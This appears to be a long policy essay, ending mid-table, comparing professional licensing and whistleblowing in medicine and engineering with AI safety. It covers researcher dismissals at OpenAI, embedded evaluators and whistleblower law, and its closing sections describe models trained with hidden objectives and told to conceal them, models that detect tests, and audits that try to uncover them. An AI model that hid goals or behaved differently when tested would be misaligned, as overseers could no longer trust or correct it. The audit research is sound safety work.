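In the United States, state boards license doctors and can suspend or end their right to practise. Practising medicine without a licence is a crime. The boards cannot watch every consultation, so they depend on complaints from patients and reports from people who see doctors at work. Many states require health professionals to report doctors whose drinking, drug use or illness makes them unsafe. The American Medical Association's code of ethics also requires doctors to report incompetent colleagues.

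Two national surveys examined how far doctors accept this duty and carry it out. Eric Campbell and colleagues surveyed doctors from six specialties in 2003 and 2004. DesRoches, Rao and colleagues (2010) surveyed doctors from seven specialties in 2009 and published the results as *Physicians' Perceptions, Preparedness for Reporting, and Experiences Related to Impaired and Incompetent Colleagues*.

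| | Survey of 2003–04 | Survey of 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors sampled | 3,504 | 3,500 |
| Doctors who replied | 1,662 | 1,891 |
| Response rate among eligible doctors | 58% (weighted) | 64% |
| Support for the duty to report | 96% agreed | 64% agreed completely |
| Failure to report, among doctors who knew of a case | 45% at least once | 33% in the most recent case |

In the first survey, 45 per cent of doctors who had encountered an unfit colleague did not say that they "always" reported. The summary by the Commonwealth Fund, a health-policy foundation, includes the original question, which also offered the answers "usually", "sometimes" and "never". Some of the 45 per cent may therefore have reported most of the cases they knew about, but the survey's abstract, which Kaplan (2008) reproduces in *Professionalism in Medicine*, gives the impression that they all stayed silent.

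The fall in support from 96 to 64 per cent is also misleading. Almost every doctor had agreed with some statements in the first survey, so the researchers revised those statements to distinguish firm from lukewarm support. They then counted only the doctors who agreed completely.

In 2009, 17 per cent of doctors knew of an unfit colleague in their own hospital, group or practice, and 67 per cent of those doctors had reported the latest case. The reporting rate was 76 per cent in hospitals and 44 per cent among doctors who worked alone or with one partner. DesRoches and colleagues suggest that doctors in small practices may not know the procedure, or may fear losing referrals from other doctors. The reporting rate was 45 per cent among graduates of foreign medical schools and 73 per cent among graduates of American ones.

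The most common reason for not reporting a colleague, given by 19 per cent of the doctors who knew of a case, was the belief that someone else was dealing with the problem. Another 15 per cent thought nothing would happen as a result of a report, and 12 per cent feared retribution. DesRoches and colleagues recommend confidential reporting and want authorities to tell people who report a colleague what happened as a result.

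These figures probably make the profession look better than it is. Campbell acknowledged to PsychiatryOnline that doctors may overstate their support for a norm and understate their failures to follow it. But nobody checked whether the colleagues were incompetent, and some cases may have been honest disagreements about a diagnosis.

DesRoches said in Scientific American's *Many physicians fail to report incompetent or incapacitated colleagues* that the findings "cast serious doubt on the ability of medicine to self-regulate", and the paper calls for stronger external regulation. An accompanying editorial, which Newswise (2010) quotes, called this aspect of self-regulation imperfect and instead recommended education and better protection for whistleblowers. These measures would address fear and ignorance of the rules, but would do less for doctors who expected nothing to happen after a report,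 because the response depends on the authorities.

Reporting is only one step towards detection. Suppose a colleague notices one in ten cases of misconduct, reports 67 per cent of those, and the disciplinary body confirms half the reports. The chance of detection is then

$$0.10 \times 0.67 \times 0.50 \approx 0.034,$$

so a penalty must be about 30 times the gain. If every colleague who noticed a case reported it, the multiple would fall only to 20. If colleagues noticed three cases in ten and went on reporting 67 per cent of them, it would fall to about 10. A surgeon's colleagues can see his shaking hands and count his complications. A researcher's colleagues may have no idea that someone has added a few principles to a training file, so a duty to report would probably achieve less in AI safety, even if people obeyed it better than doctors do.

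### Harold Shipman and the reform of British medicine

Harold Shipman, a family doctor in Hyde, near Manchester, murdered patients for more than two decades, mostly by injecting them with diamorphine. A public inquiry led by the judge Janet Smith identified 215 victims and put the likely total at about 250. In 1976 a court convicted him of forging prescriptions for another opioid, to which he was addicted. The General Medical Council (GMC), which licenses British doctors, sent him a warning letter and let him keep practising.

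Doctors at a neighbouring practice countersigned Shipman's cremation forms, and in March 1998 one of them, Linda Reynolds, eventually told the coroner that his patients were dying at a suspicious rate. The police investigated poorly and closed the case within weeks. Shipman killed three more patients before the last victim's daughter became suspicious of a will he had forged.

Smith reported in 2004 that the GMC had been too inclined to protect doctors. At the time, most of its members were doctors whom other doctors had elected. The main reforms came slowly:

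- *2008*: Disciplinary panels began to decide facts on the balance of probabilities. They had previously used the stricter standard of criminal courts.
- *2009*: Elections to the council ended, and lay people took half the seats.
- *2012*: A separate tribunal service took over disciplinary hearings, so the GMC's own investigators no longer brought cases before its own panels. Doctors also began to undergo "revalidation", a review every five years of whether they are fit to practise.
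- *2024*: Independent doctors called medical examiners began to review every death in England and Wales that a coroner does not investigate.

DeMarzo and colleagues would predict that a profession tends to protect its members, and the first three reforms make that harder. They might not have stopped Shipman, who was popular with his patients and could well have passed a review. Medical examiners address his case more directly, because he certified his victims' deaths himself and usually gave a natural cause. They became compulsory more than 20 years after Smith called for better checks on death certificates. AI developers also certify their own work when they test a model and publish only the score.

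### Engineers' duty to the public

The first duty in the code of the US National Society of Professional Engineers is to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". If an employer overrules an engineer's judgement in a way that endangers life or property, the engineer must notify the employer or client and any other appropriate authority. The code binds the society's members, and state boards enforce similar rules on every licensed engineer.

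To get a licence, an engineer normally needs an approved degree, several years of supervised experience and passing scores on two exams. She can then put her seal on the plans for a bridge or building. The seal certifies that she prepared the design or closely supervised it, and she can lose her licence if the design is negligent. Officials who approve construction usually refuse plans that lack a seal.

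Most US states let manufacturers use unlicensed engineers to design their own products, and many also exempt utilities, so most American engineers never need a licence. Fraud inside a manufacturer, such as Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, often involves products that don't need a licensed engineer's seal.

In September 2018 a gas company in Massachusetts replaced an old main but left its pressure sensors attached to the disused pipe. As the pressure there fell, the system pumped more gas into people's homes, causing fires and explosions that killed one person. No licensed engineer had sealed the plans, because the state exempted utilities from that requirement. Federal investigators recommended abolishing the exemption, and Massachusetts did so before the end of the year. A seal would have made a named engineer responsible for checking the plans, though that engineer might still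 have missed the problem with the sensors.

### The Citicorp Center

William LeMessurier was the structural engineer for the Citicorp Center, a 59-storey tower in New York that opened in 1977. It stands on tall columns at the middle of each side rather than at the corners, because a church occupied one corner of the site. In 1978, after a student asked about the design, LeMessurier looked again at diagonal winds and calculated that they would put 40 per cent more strain on some of the braces. By then he also knew that his firm had let the builders bolt joints he had designed to be welded. He estimated that if a power cut disabled the device that steadied the tower, a storm of the kind New York gets about once in 16 years could bring it down.

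LeMessurier reported his own mistake, though he feared doing so would ruin him. Citicorp agreed to repairs, and welders worked at night for about three months to strengthen more than 200 joints. LeMessurier kept his licence, and engineering courses have often presented him as a model.

People who worked in the tower or lived nearby did not learn of the flaw until 1995, when the *New Yorker* published the story. Officials had quietly prepared an evacuation plan, and a hurricane approached the city during the repairs before turning out to sea. Meanwhile, the company said that the work posed no danger to anyone. As in coordinated disclosure, LeMessurier had told those who could fix the flaw, but nobody then told the public. Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology later suggested that the diagonal winds were less dangerous than he had calculated. Because the affair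 stayed secret for 17 years, other engineers could not check his calculations or learn from them sooner.

LeMessurier's conscience probably mattered more than the threat of discipline, since few people understood the tower well enough to catch him. The professional code may have helped by making his duty clear, but it did not give the tower's occupants a right to know.

### Public discipline in Quebec

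Professional bodies can show outsiders how they treat members who break the rules. In Quebec, the engineers' professional order has a disciplinary council whose decisions have been public since 2001. *Canary in the Mine* (2025) describes a study of the council's decisions from 2010 to 2024 that uses a language model to help sort them by the article of the code each engineer violated. Anyone can do similar research on these decisions, but the public rarely learns why an AI laboratory dismissed someone.

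Publication did not make the order effective. A public inquiry into corruption in Quebec's construction industry exposed engineers who had helped firms rig bids, and the provincial government put the order under trusteeship from 2016 to 2019. DeMarzo and colleagues describe this kind of government threat, but in Quebec the government had to carry it out.

### A licence that few software engineers wanted

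Texas began licensing software engineers in 1998. The following year, the Association for Computing Machinery, the largest society for computer scientists, opposed licensing because it thought the idea was premature and did not expect licensing to make software more reliable. The national council that writes engineering examinations nevertheless introduced one for software in 2013. Only 81 people took it in its first five sittings, and the council dropped it after April 2019.

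Software engineers had little reason to take the licensing examination, because employers did not ask for a licence and the exemption for industry meant that the law seldom required one. Bridge designers accept years of supervision and two examinations because they cannot seal plans without a licence. An optional licence for AI researchers would probably attract as few candidates as the software licence did, unless governments or large customers refused to accept work without one.

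Computing societies have relied on codes of conduct instead. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a law article that treats events of 2016 as recent, argues that software engineers lack a concrete ethical framework for their decisions. It cites the British Computer Society's code and recommends review boards, ethics committees and better teaching. The society can expel members who break its code, but they can still write software.

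### What a licence could add to AI safety

AI safety has no licence, no protected title and no shared disciplinary body. A company that dismisses a researcher for hiding the flaws in a safety test cannot stop a competitor from hiring him.

In *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), the law professor Chinmayi Sharma proposes that engineers should need a licence to build commercial AI products. They would also develop technical standards and police themselves. She traces many of AI's harms to engineers who do not know how to build better systems, or whose employers tell them not to. Her proposal covers AI engineers in general, so it would include those who build safety methods into products.

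A licence could strengthen an engineer's position against her employer. If a manager today orders her to train a chatbot to favour one political party and she refuses, the manager can give the task to someone else. If only licensed engineers could train chatbots and their code forbade this kind of bias, any replacement would risk the same penalty as she would. The code would have to be clear, though, and someone would have to find out about violations.

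Personal sign-off might also reduce false assurance. The water company described earlier advertised a valid proof that depended on a sensor assumption its staff knew was doubtful. An engineer who had to seal the claim would have had good reason to ask for the maintenance logs. AI agents make it more important to name a responsible person. *Artificial Intelligence in Mechanical Engineering* (2026) argues that AI tools cannot be moral or legal agents, and that engineers who delegate their judgement to them undermine responsibility, due diligence and the commitment to public safety. Disciplining Philipp's agent for telling a proof tool to assume the claims it could not prove would have been pointless, but an engineer who had sealed the agent's report would have been accountable for it.

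### The case against licensing

A licensing body needs to know what competent work looks like. Structural engineers have building codes and long experience of why buildings collapse. Tests of AI systems are a less reliable guide to safety, so even a careful researcher can approve a dangerous model. A professional seal on her report might then mislead people, because they would expect it to be as reliable as an engineer's seal on a bridge design.

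Restricting entry would also do more damage in AI safety than in medicine. Arrow worried that licensing excluded people who could do simple medical tasks cheaply. In AI safety, it could exclude people who check on insiders, such as an exiled journalist who tests a chatbot for political slant or a student who rebuilds a model from a published description. A law could avoid this by licensing only people who build or approve commercial products, which would resemble Sharma's proposal and leave research open to anyone.

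Members of the new profession would mostly work for the companies they were supposed to restrain. DeMarzo and colleagues assume a self-regulator serves its members, and here the members' pay would depend on the companies' success. Lay members and separate tribunals, as in Britain, could reduce the problem, but the lay members would need enough technical skill to question the experts.

A state could also use licensing for its own ends. Some Soviet psychiatrists, who were qualified doctors, diagnosed dissidents with mental illnesses so that the authorities could lock them up in hospitals. The profession at home did not stop this. Psychiatrists abroad condemned it, and in 1983 the Soviet society left the World Psychiatric Association when it faced expulsion. A government that orders developers to censor their models could similarly take away the licence of any engineer who refused. Licensing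 there would make insider misuse easier, and an international society without legal powers might do more to help the engineer.

A licensing law would also fail to cover many forms of misuse. Rewriting a system prompt takes little expertise, so a company could give the task to someone in marketing. Companies would probably lobby for an exemption like the one manufacturers have, and some could move the work abroad.

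### Proposals that stop short of a licence

Some recent proposals would not change who may do the work. *Artificial Intelligence in Mechanical Engineering* recommends professional guidelines, codes of conduct and changes to what engineers study. Navaie's ECAISA code requires signatures from a review committee. These work a little like an engineer's seal, but a member who signed dishonestly could lose only his reputation, not his right to work.

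Arrow's option of certification lies between a code and a licence. Anyone could still study or test AI systems, but a developer that relied on a safety test to justify a release would need a certified person's signature. The certifying body could publish its decisions, as in Quebec, and withdraw the certificate of anyone who signed a claim without checking it. This would make individuals responsible for the claims that matter most to outsiders. But certification works only if somebody demands it. The software examination failed for lack of that demand, and AI companies are unlikely to create it if their customers cannot tell a careful safety test from a careless one.

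## Confidentiality and researchers who raise concerns

A certifying body can withdraw the certificate of someone who signed a false safety claim only if it learns that the claim was false. A colleague will often have to report this, because outsiders rarely see how a company trains and tests its models. But colleagues have signed confidentiality agreements, which help keep hazardous methods from spreading.

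Suppose an engineer opens a training folder and finds a list of principles for training a chatbot to favour one political party. The same folder contains prompts that get around the model's safeguards. Her contract forbids her to show company files to outsiders. That rule makes sense for the prompts, which a criminal could use, but it also discourages her from showing anyone the principles. She can complain to her manager, who may have ordered the political bias. She can also resign and describe the problem in general terms, but the company can deny it and nobody can check her claim.

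### The right to warn

When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, although this put nearly $2 million of his shares at risk. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In June 2024, he and 12 other current and former laboratory employees published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help, because they protect people who report illegal conduct, and many of the risks the signatories feared were not yet illegal. The signatories also doubted that companies would supervise themselves, because companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective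 oversight" (quoted in NBC Los Angeles, *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*).

The signatories asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and to let staff discuss those risks in public as long as they protected trade secrets. They wanted staff to have an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. They also asked companies not to punish people who made confidential information public after those channels had failed.

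Protecting employees who go public brings back the unilateralist's curse, since one employee who wrongly decides that the other channels have failed could release something dangerous. A channel that employees trust would reduce this risk by giving them less reason to go public.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers read this "chain of thought" to catch misbehaviour, and in 2025 Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak led a paper urging developers to preserve it. Jasmine Wang was a co-author, and by the summer of 2026 all three worked at OpenAI. The fullest account of what followed is a Wall Street Journal article, which the Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

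That summer, staff at several companies were discussing designs that would let a model reason for longer and write down less. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to Greenblatt's proposal on OpenAI's internal messaging system, and by August he and others had written a similar one. Balesni says OpenAI authorised him to discuss the new proposal with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

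OpenAI agreed to let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigate the July attack on Hugging Face. Korbak was the main technical contact. METR hired Greenblatt to help read the records, and Korbak wrote to him on OpenAI's system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting "confused". But he acknowledged that month that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, according to Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff asked Balesni, Korbak and Wang to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had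 set their chats with Greenblatt to disappear. A week later, on 1 October according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, OpenAI called all three into meetings at the same hour and fired them.

OpenAI says its investigation found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". Its statement of 9 October, reproduced by Financial Express, says there was a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described. OpenAI also told the American broadcaster NPR that the three had broken the rules more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. KJZZ also carries NPR's article, as *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but says this was not the only reason for the firings. It denies ever firing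 anyone for raising concerns, and says it forgives good-faith mistakes and encourages critical debate about safety. It has given few details because it generally keeps employment matters private.

The three researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside OpenAI. Korbak says the company told him orally that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted by Indian Express (2026). According to Balesni, the company said he had talked too much to outside safety organisations, though he had kept his managers informed. Wang says OpenAI told her she was fired for opening an executive's email. The company had given her access to the executive's email for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove that access. She says she opened a sensitive message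 by mistake and immediately told the executive. All three say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Balesni wrote on X that he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests, Associated Press (2026) reported.

Parts of both accounts could be true. An employee can break a rule about messaging apps without leaking anything, and a company can enforce that rule more strictly against someone it finds troublesome. To judge the case, outsiders would need to know what OpenAI thinks the researchers disclosed, whether its written rules forbade this at the time, and how it treated other staff who did the same. OpenAI has published none of this. No one has publicly identified The Information's source, and Greenblatt, who now works for METR, denies that it was him.

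The blogger Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, found that most outside commentators believed the researchers, partly because of earlier disputes at the company. In 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner for allegedly leaking what he described as a harmless brainstorming document. Mowshowitz accepts that OpenAI may have good legal or ethical reasons for saying little. OpenAI's record is a reason to ask for evidence, but it cannot show what happened this time.

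On 29 October, 20 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked OpenAI to explain by 13 November what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, says the lawmakers also cited a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to that report, executives replied that testing had to move fast to keep releases on schedule. If this is accurate, executives who could have acted on the warning put the schedule first. Five days after the lawmakers' deadline, another NPR article, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026), mentioned the dismissals but included no further explanation from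 OpenAI.

### David Robinson's argument about culture

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI at about the same time. He had led the writing of its safety reports for 12 major launches and of its current policy on dangerous capabilities. In an essay that Mowshowitz quotes, he argues that new rules and laws will not be enough unless the companies' culture changes. As far as he knows, he never met a colleague in three and a half years who had worked on keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. He wants laboratories to have several layers of protection, so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. He also thinks they need new science before they build much more capable systems, because nobody yet knows how to ensure that such systems behave safely when people are not watching.

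Joshua Achiam, who works at OpenAI, called Robinson's criticism of the company's safety engineering "substantial and correct". Mowshowitz agrees about culture but thinks methods from other industries would still be inadequate for an AI that surpasses humans.

Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report errors and near misses to NASA, which cannot suspend their licences. NASA removes names before it shares the lessons, and pilots who promptly report an unintended violation can usually avoid a penalty. A laboratory could copy this system for accidents, since it would want to learn from them. The system would help less with insider misuse, because an engineer would be reporting something her employer had done on purpose.

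### Evaluators inside the laboratories

An outsider with access to confidential material could examine evidence that employees cannot publish. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting such evaluators. On 12 September Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same and spoke of "employee-like access". Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. The evaluators see this material and publish their conclusions.

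METR began work at Anthropic in October, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares three of these arrangements, using details from the companies, the evaluators and press reports.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
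|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Agreed parts of training, testing and internal use | A few models, chosen tests and past records |
| Contact with staff | Encouraged, with some subjects excluded | Pre-approved staff | Pre-approved researchers |
| Publication | No approval needed; limited redactions | After OpenAI redacts confidential details | After redactions; nothing on internal-only models |

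Many researchers think OpenAI's programme falls short of Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not "employee-like". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, told NPR, in an article carried by Boise State Public Radio, that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has too much control over what the assessors investigate, though the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and OpenAI's voluntary decision to admit them, but he agrees that the company has not kept Altman's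 promise.

The rules on contact matter most for an employee with a concern. If someone who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. An engineer who wanted to report the folder would therefore have to identify herself to OpenAI first. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to more people, but that request could also identify her.

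Anthropic's terms are better in this respect. The company encourages staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues working on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. But staff are not supposed to share details of a model's architecture, or internal design, because these could leak. The architecture is commercially valuable, and it can determine whether people can follow the model's reasoning. An Anthropic employee with the same worry as Balesni might therefore be unable to show METR the details.

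Some of the agreements limit what the companies can hide. Transluce will report which of its requests OpenAI refused, and will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research may publicly explain the limits of its work, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR can say whether it thinks Anthropic's redactions were justified. Readers will at least know that something is missing and how much the evaluators think it matters.

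### What the law protects

Whistleblower laws protect certain people when they report certain kinds of information to certain recipients. A person whose report fails any of these tests may have no special protection. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is aimed at developers of the most advanced models. The European Union's general whistleblower directive of 2019 has covered violations of the AI Act since August 2026. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a US federal bill, would apply nationwide.

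| | SB 53 | EU directive | US federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection? | Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, former staff, contractors, job applicants and others | Current and former employees and contractors |
| What can they report? | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | Violations of the AI Act and other listed EU laws | Security weaknesses, violations of federal law, or a failure to respond to a serious danger |
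| To whom? | The state's attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company able to act | A company channel or an authority; the public in limited cases | Federal authorities, Congress, or people in the company able to act |
| Does a lawful but harmful use qualify? | Only if it creates such a danger | Usually not | Only if it seriously endangers public safety, public health or national security |

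SB 53 overrides confidentiality agreements that would prevent a protected report. But it defines catastrophe narrowly, as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident such as an attack with a biological weapon. The engineer with the folder would probably not qualify for this protection, because assessing such risks is not her job and political bias does not fit the definition.

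A safety tester would have a stronger case if her company hid that its chatbot had failed a test of whether it would help someone make biological weapons. SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so she could report the deception as a violation. If the company lied in the same way about a test of historical accuracy, SB 53 would not protect her. Another California law protects employees who report a suspected violation of almost any law, and it might help her if the company had advertised the chatbot as politically neutral. Without such a claim, she might have no violation to report.

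EU law covers more people, but it also depends on finding a violation. The AI Act bans manipulative techniques that seriously distort people's decisions and are likely to cause significant harm. This ban might cover a chatbot that secretly favours one party before an election, but probably not one that refuses to discuss a massacre. The directive also protects people who report conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without strictly breaking it, which could help in borderline cases.

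Even if an employee meets the tests, her employer may say it fired her for another reason. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. OpenAI cited unrelated misconduct, which she denies, and outsiders cannot tell who is right. SB 53 makes such a case easier to bring. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, the company must provide clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

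The federal bill would help employees outside California most, but it may not pass. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026. It was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). It will lapse if it has not passed when the new Congress meets in January. Democrats will then control both chambers, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says it is unclear what they will do about AI.

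A different bill could weaken existing whistleblower protection. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that a proposed federal law would, according to one sponsor's office, take over the frontier safety rules of California, New York and Illinois. If it displaced the whistleblower provisions of California's SB 53 without replacing them, employees there would have less protection.

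Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill lists an outside evaluator such as METR among the protected recipients. An employee who talks to one therefore depends mainly on the company's permission, and the extent of that permission is part of the dispute between OpenAI and Korbak. The EU directive offers a possible solution by letting companies appoint an outside organisation to run their reporting channel.

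### A channel for hazardous evidence

The engineer first needs a recipient who is allowed to see the folder and whom she can approach without telling her employer. An embedded evaluator could be that recipient if its contract permitted private conversations. She could tell the evaluator where the folder is without sending the dangerous prompts, and provide a hash of the contents so that it could detect any later change to the files. The evaluator could then inspect the folder on a company computer, along with many unrelated folders, so that the inspection did not identify her as the source.

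She also needs written rules on what she may share, with whom and how. The three researchers asked OpenAI for such rules in their letter. The rules could let staff discuss general concerns freely but share file locations and technical details only with the evaluator or a regulator. They should also cover messaging apps, since OpenAI and Korbak disagree about whether using disappearing messages on Signal is a breach of policy or a sensible precaution. Clear rules would also help the company, because an employee who ignored them could not easily claim to have misunderstood.

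If a company disciplines a researcher who has raised a concern, it should tell her in writing which rule she broke, what she did and when. It could keep this explanation confidential to protect its secrets and her privacy. It should also answer her report in writing. SB 53 already requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to employees who use it. This may help with a problem also seen in medicine, where some doctors stay silent because they expect nothing to happen if they report a concern.

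An appeal should go to people who took no part in the original decision. They would need to see the confidential evidence and have the power to reverse a dismissal. In the OpenAI case, such a panel could have read the messages and the company's rules, then announced, without revealing any secrets, whether the dismissals were justified. OpenAI's safety committee already hears complaints from Transluce and might do the same for employees. The committee would be a poor choice if the board itself had approved the misuse, so the engineer would also need to be able to go to a regulator.

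Like any outside review, this channel makes a leak more likely, and someone has to investigate reports that turn out to be mistaken. It also cannot make a company stop a harmful practice that is legal. The evaluator might confirm that the chatbot favours one party, and the company might carry on anyway. The contract should therefore let the evaluator publish that finding while keeping the prompts and technical details secret. This would not work in a country where the government had ordered the bias. An engineer there would have to report it to someone abroad, which could be a crime.

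## Outside audits and what they can detect

An evaluator who gets a tip from the engineer with the folder knows where to look. Usually there is no tip, and an auditor has to search for concealed misuse in a system whose makers want it to look normal. Outsiders have succeeded at this before, with a random-number generator and with diesel cars. Officials withdrew their support for the generator six years after the public warning, and it took sixteen months to get a confession about the cars.

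### A trapdoor in a random-number standard

Encryption depends on secret numbers that nobody else can predict. In June 2006 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a standard for generating them. One of its methods, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA.

The method uses two fixed points, $P$ and $Q$, on an elliptic curve. Multiplying such a point by a whole number is easy, but working out the number from the result is practically impossible. At each step the generator holds a secret number $s$. It outputs most of the digits of $sQ$ and uses $sP$ to set the next secret number. Now suppose the person who chose the points first picked a number $d$ and set $P = dQ$. That person can fill in the missing digits of $sQ$ by trial and error and then calculate

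$$d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP,$$

which gives the next secret number and therefore every later output.

At the Crypto 2007 conference, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson showed from the published standard that a trapdoor was possible. According to Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*, an attacker who knew the secret number $d$ would need only 32 bytes of output to exploit it. Shumow and Ferguson could not show whether anyone held that number, because nobody can calculate $d$ from $P$ and $Q$.

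There were other reasons for suspicion. Route Fifty's *Suspect NIST crypto standard long thought to have a back door* (2013) reports that Dutch researchers called the method insecure in 2006. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier pointed out in 2007 that it was about a thousand times slower than the other methods in the standard, and that its numbers were slightly biased.

The cryptography company Certicom already knew about the trapdoor by 2005 and was trying to patent ways to exploit and prevent it. Project Bullrun describes patent records indicating that the NSA also knew by then. Certicom's application became public in July 2006, a month after the standard, but the company never drew attention to it. Publishing a document allows outsiders to detect a problem only if someone with the right skills reads it.

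NIST recommended against using Dual_EC only in September 2013, after newspapers reported on NSA documents leaked by Edward Snowden. Companies had already built the method into important security products without outside cryptographers knowing. *The strange story of "Extended Random"*, a blog post on a related case, says that people who look for backdoors "never really get absolute proof", because an innocent mistake could usually explain the evidence.

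Cryptographers avoid this difficulty with a norm that designers should generate constants in a way anyone can check, for example by taking the first digits of pi or the hash of a published phrase. A designer who had to accept whatever point came out of a hash could not have started from $d$, so nobody would have to prove bad intent. NIST's standard gave no such origin for its points.

An AI developer could follow the same norm when choosing test questions. For example, a company that advertises its chatbot's scores on history tests could announce a random procedure in advance and use it to draw questions from a public encyclopedia. The company then could not deliberately leave out questions about 1989. The norm would not help with a list of training principles, because the developer has to choose those.

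### Volkswagen's test mode

In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University drove three diesel cars around California with portable equipment that measured the exhaust. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit, had commissioned the work, hoping to show that American diesels were clean. On the road, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. Both models had passed the official test, in which a car runs on rollers in a laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, so neither the equipment nor the roads could explain the difference.

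Volkswagen's software monitored signs of a test, such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on rollers. It turned the emission controls up when it detected a test and down at other times. The researchers had not seen the code and did not know it did this. They needed only cars they could hire or borrow, a published limit, a comparison car and a test the software didn't detect.

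Getting an explanation took longer. After the researchers published their results in May 2014, Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars to fix them. California's regulator tested the repaired cars and found that they still emitted too much. In September 2015, when regulators were threatening not to approve its 2016 models, Volkswagen admitted that it had used software to cheat on emissions tests. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

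An auditor of a language model has a harder job than either group. The cryptographers could read the whole method, but nobody can read a model's billions of weights in the same way. The car researchers could drive a fairly typical route, but people ask chatbots about all kinds of things, and a planted behaviour may appear in only a few conversations. Models can also detect some tests, as the software in the Volkswagens did.

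### Audits of models with planted aims

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could find an objective that had been trained into a model. They trained the model to pursue high scores from its reward system in ways its designers had not intended, and to conceal that objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

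The teams had different levels of access to the model. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that interpretability tools could recover the hidden objective, whereas asking the model about it directly never worked under realistic conditions. The result is encouraging, but it comes from four teams and one model. The teams were also looking for something the organisers had put there, whereas an ordinary auditor does not know whether there is anything to find.

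People cannot repeat such an audit once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor and built 56 models for it to examine. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as slightly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing references when asked for sources on AI safety. They also trained the models not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any was right.

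| Tools the agent had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
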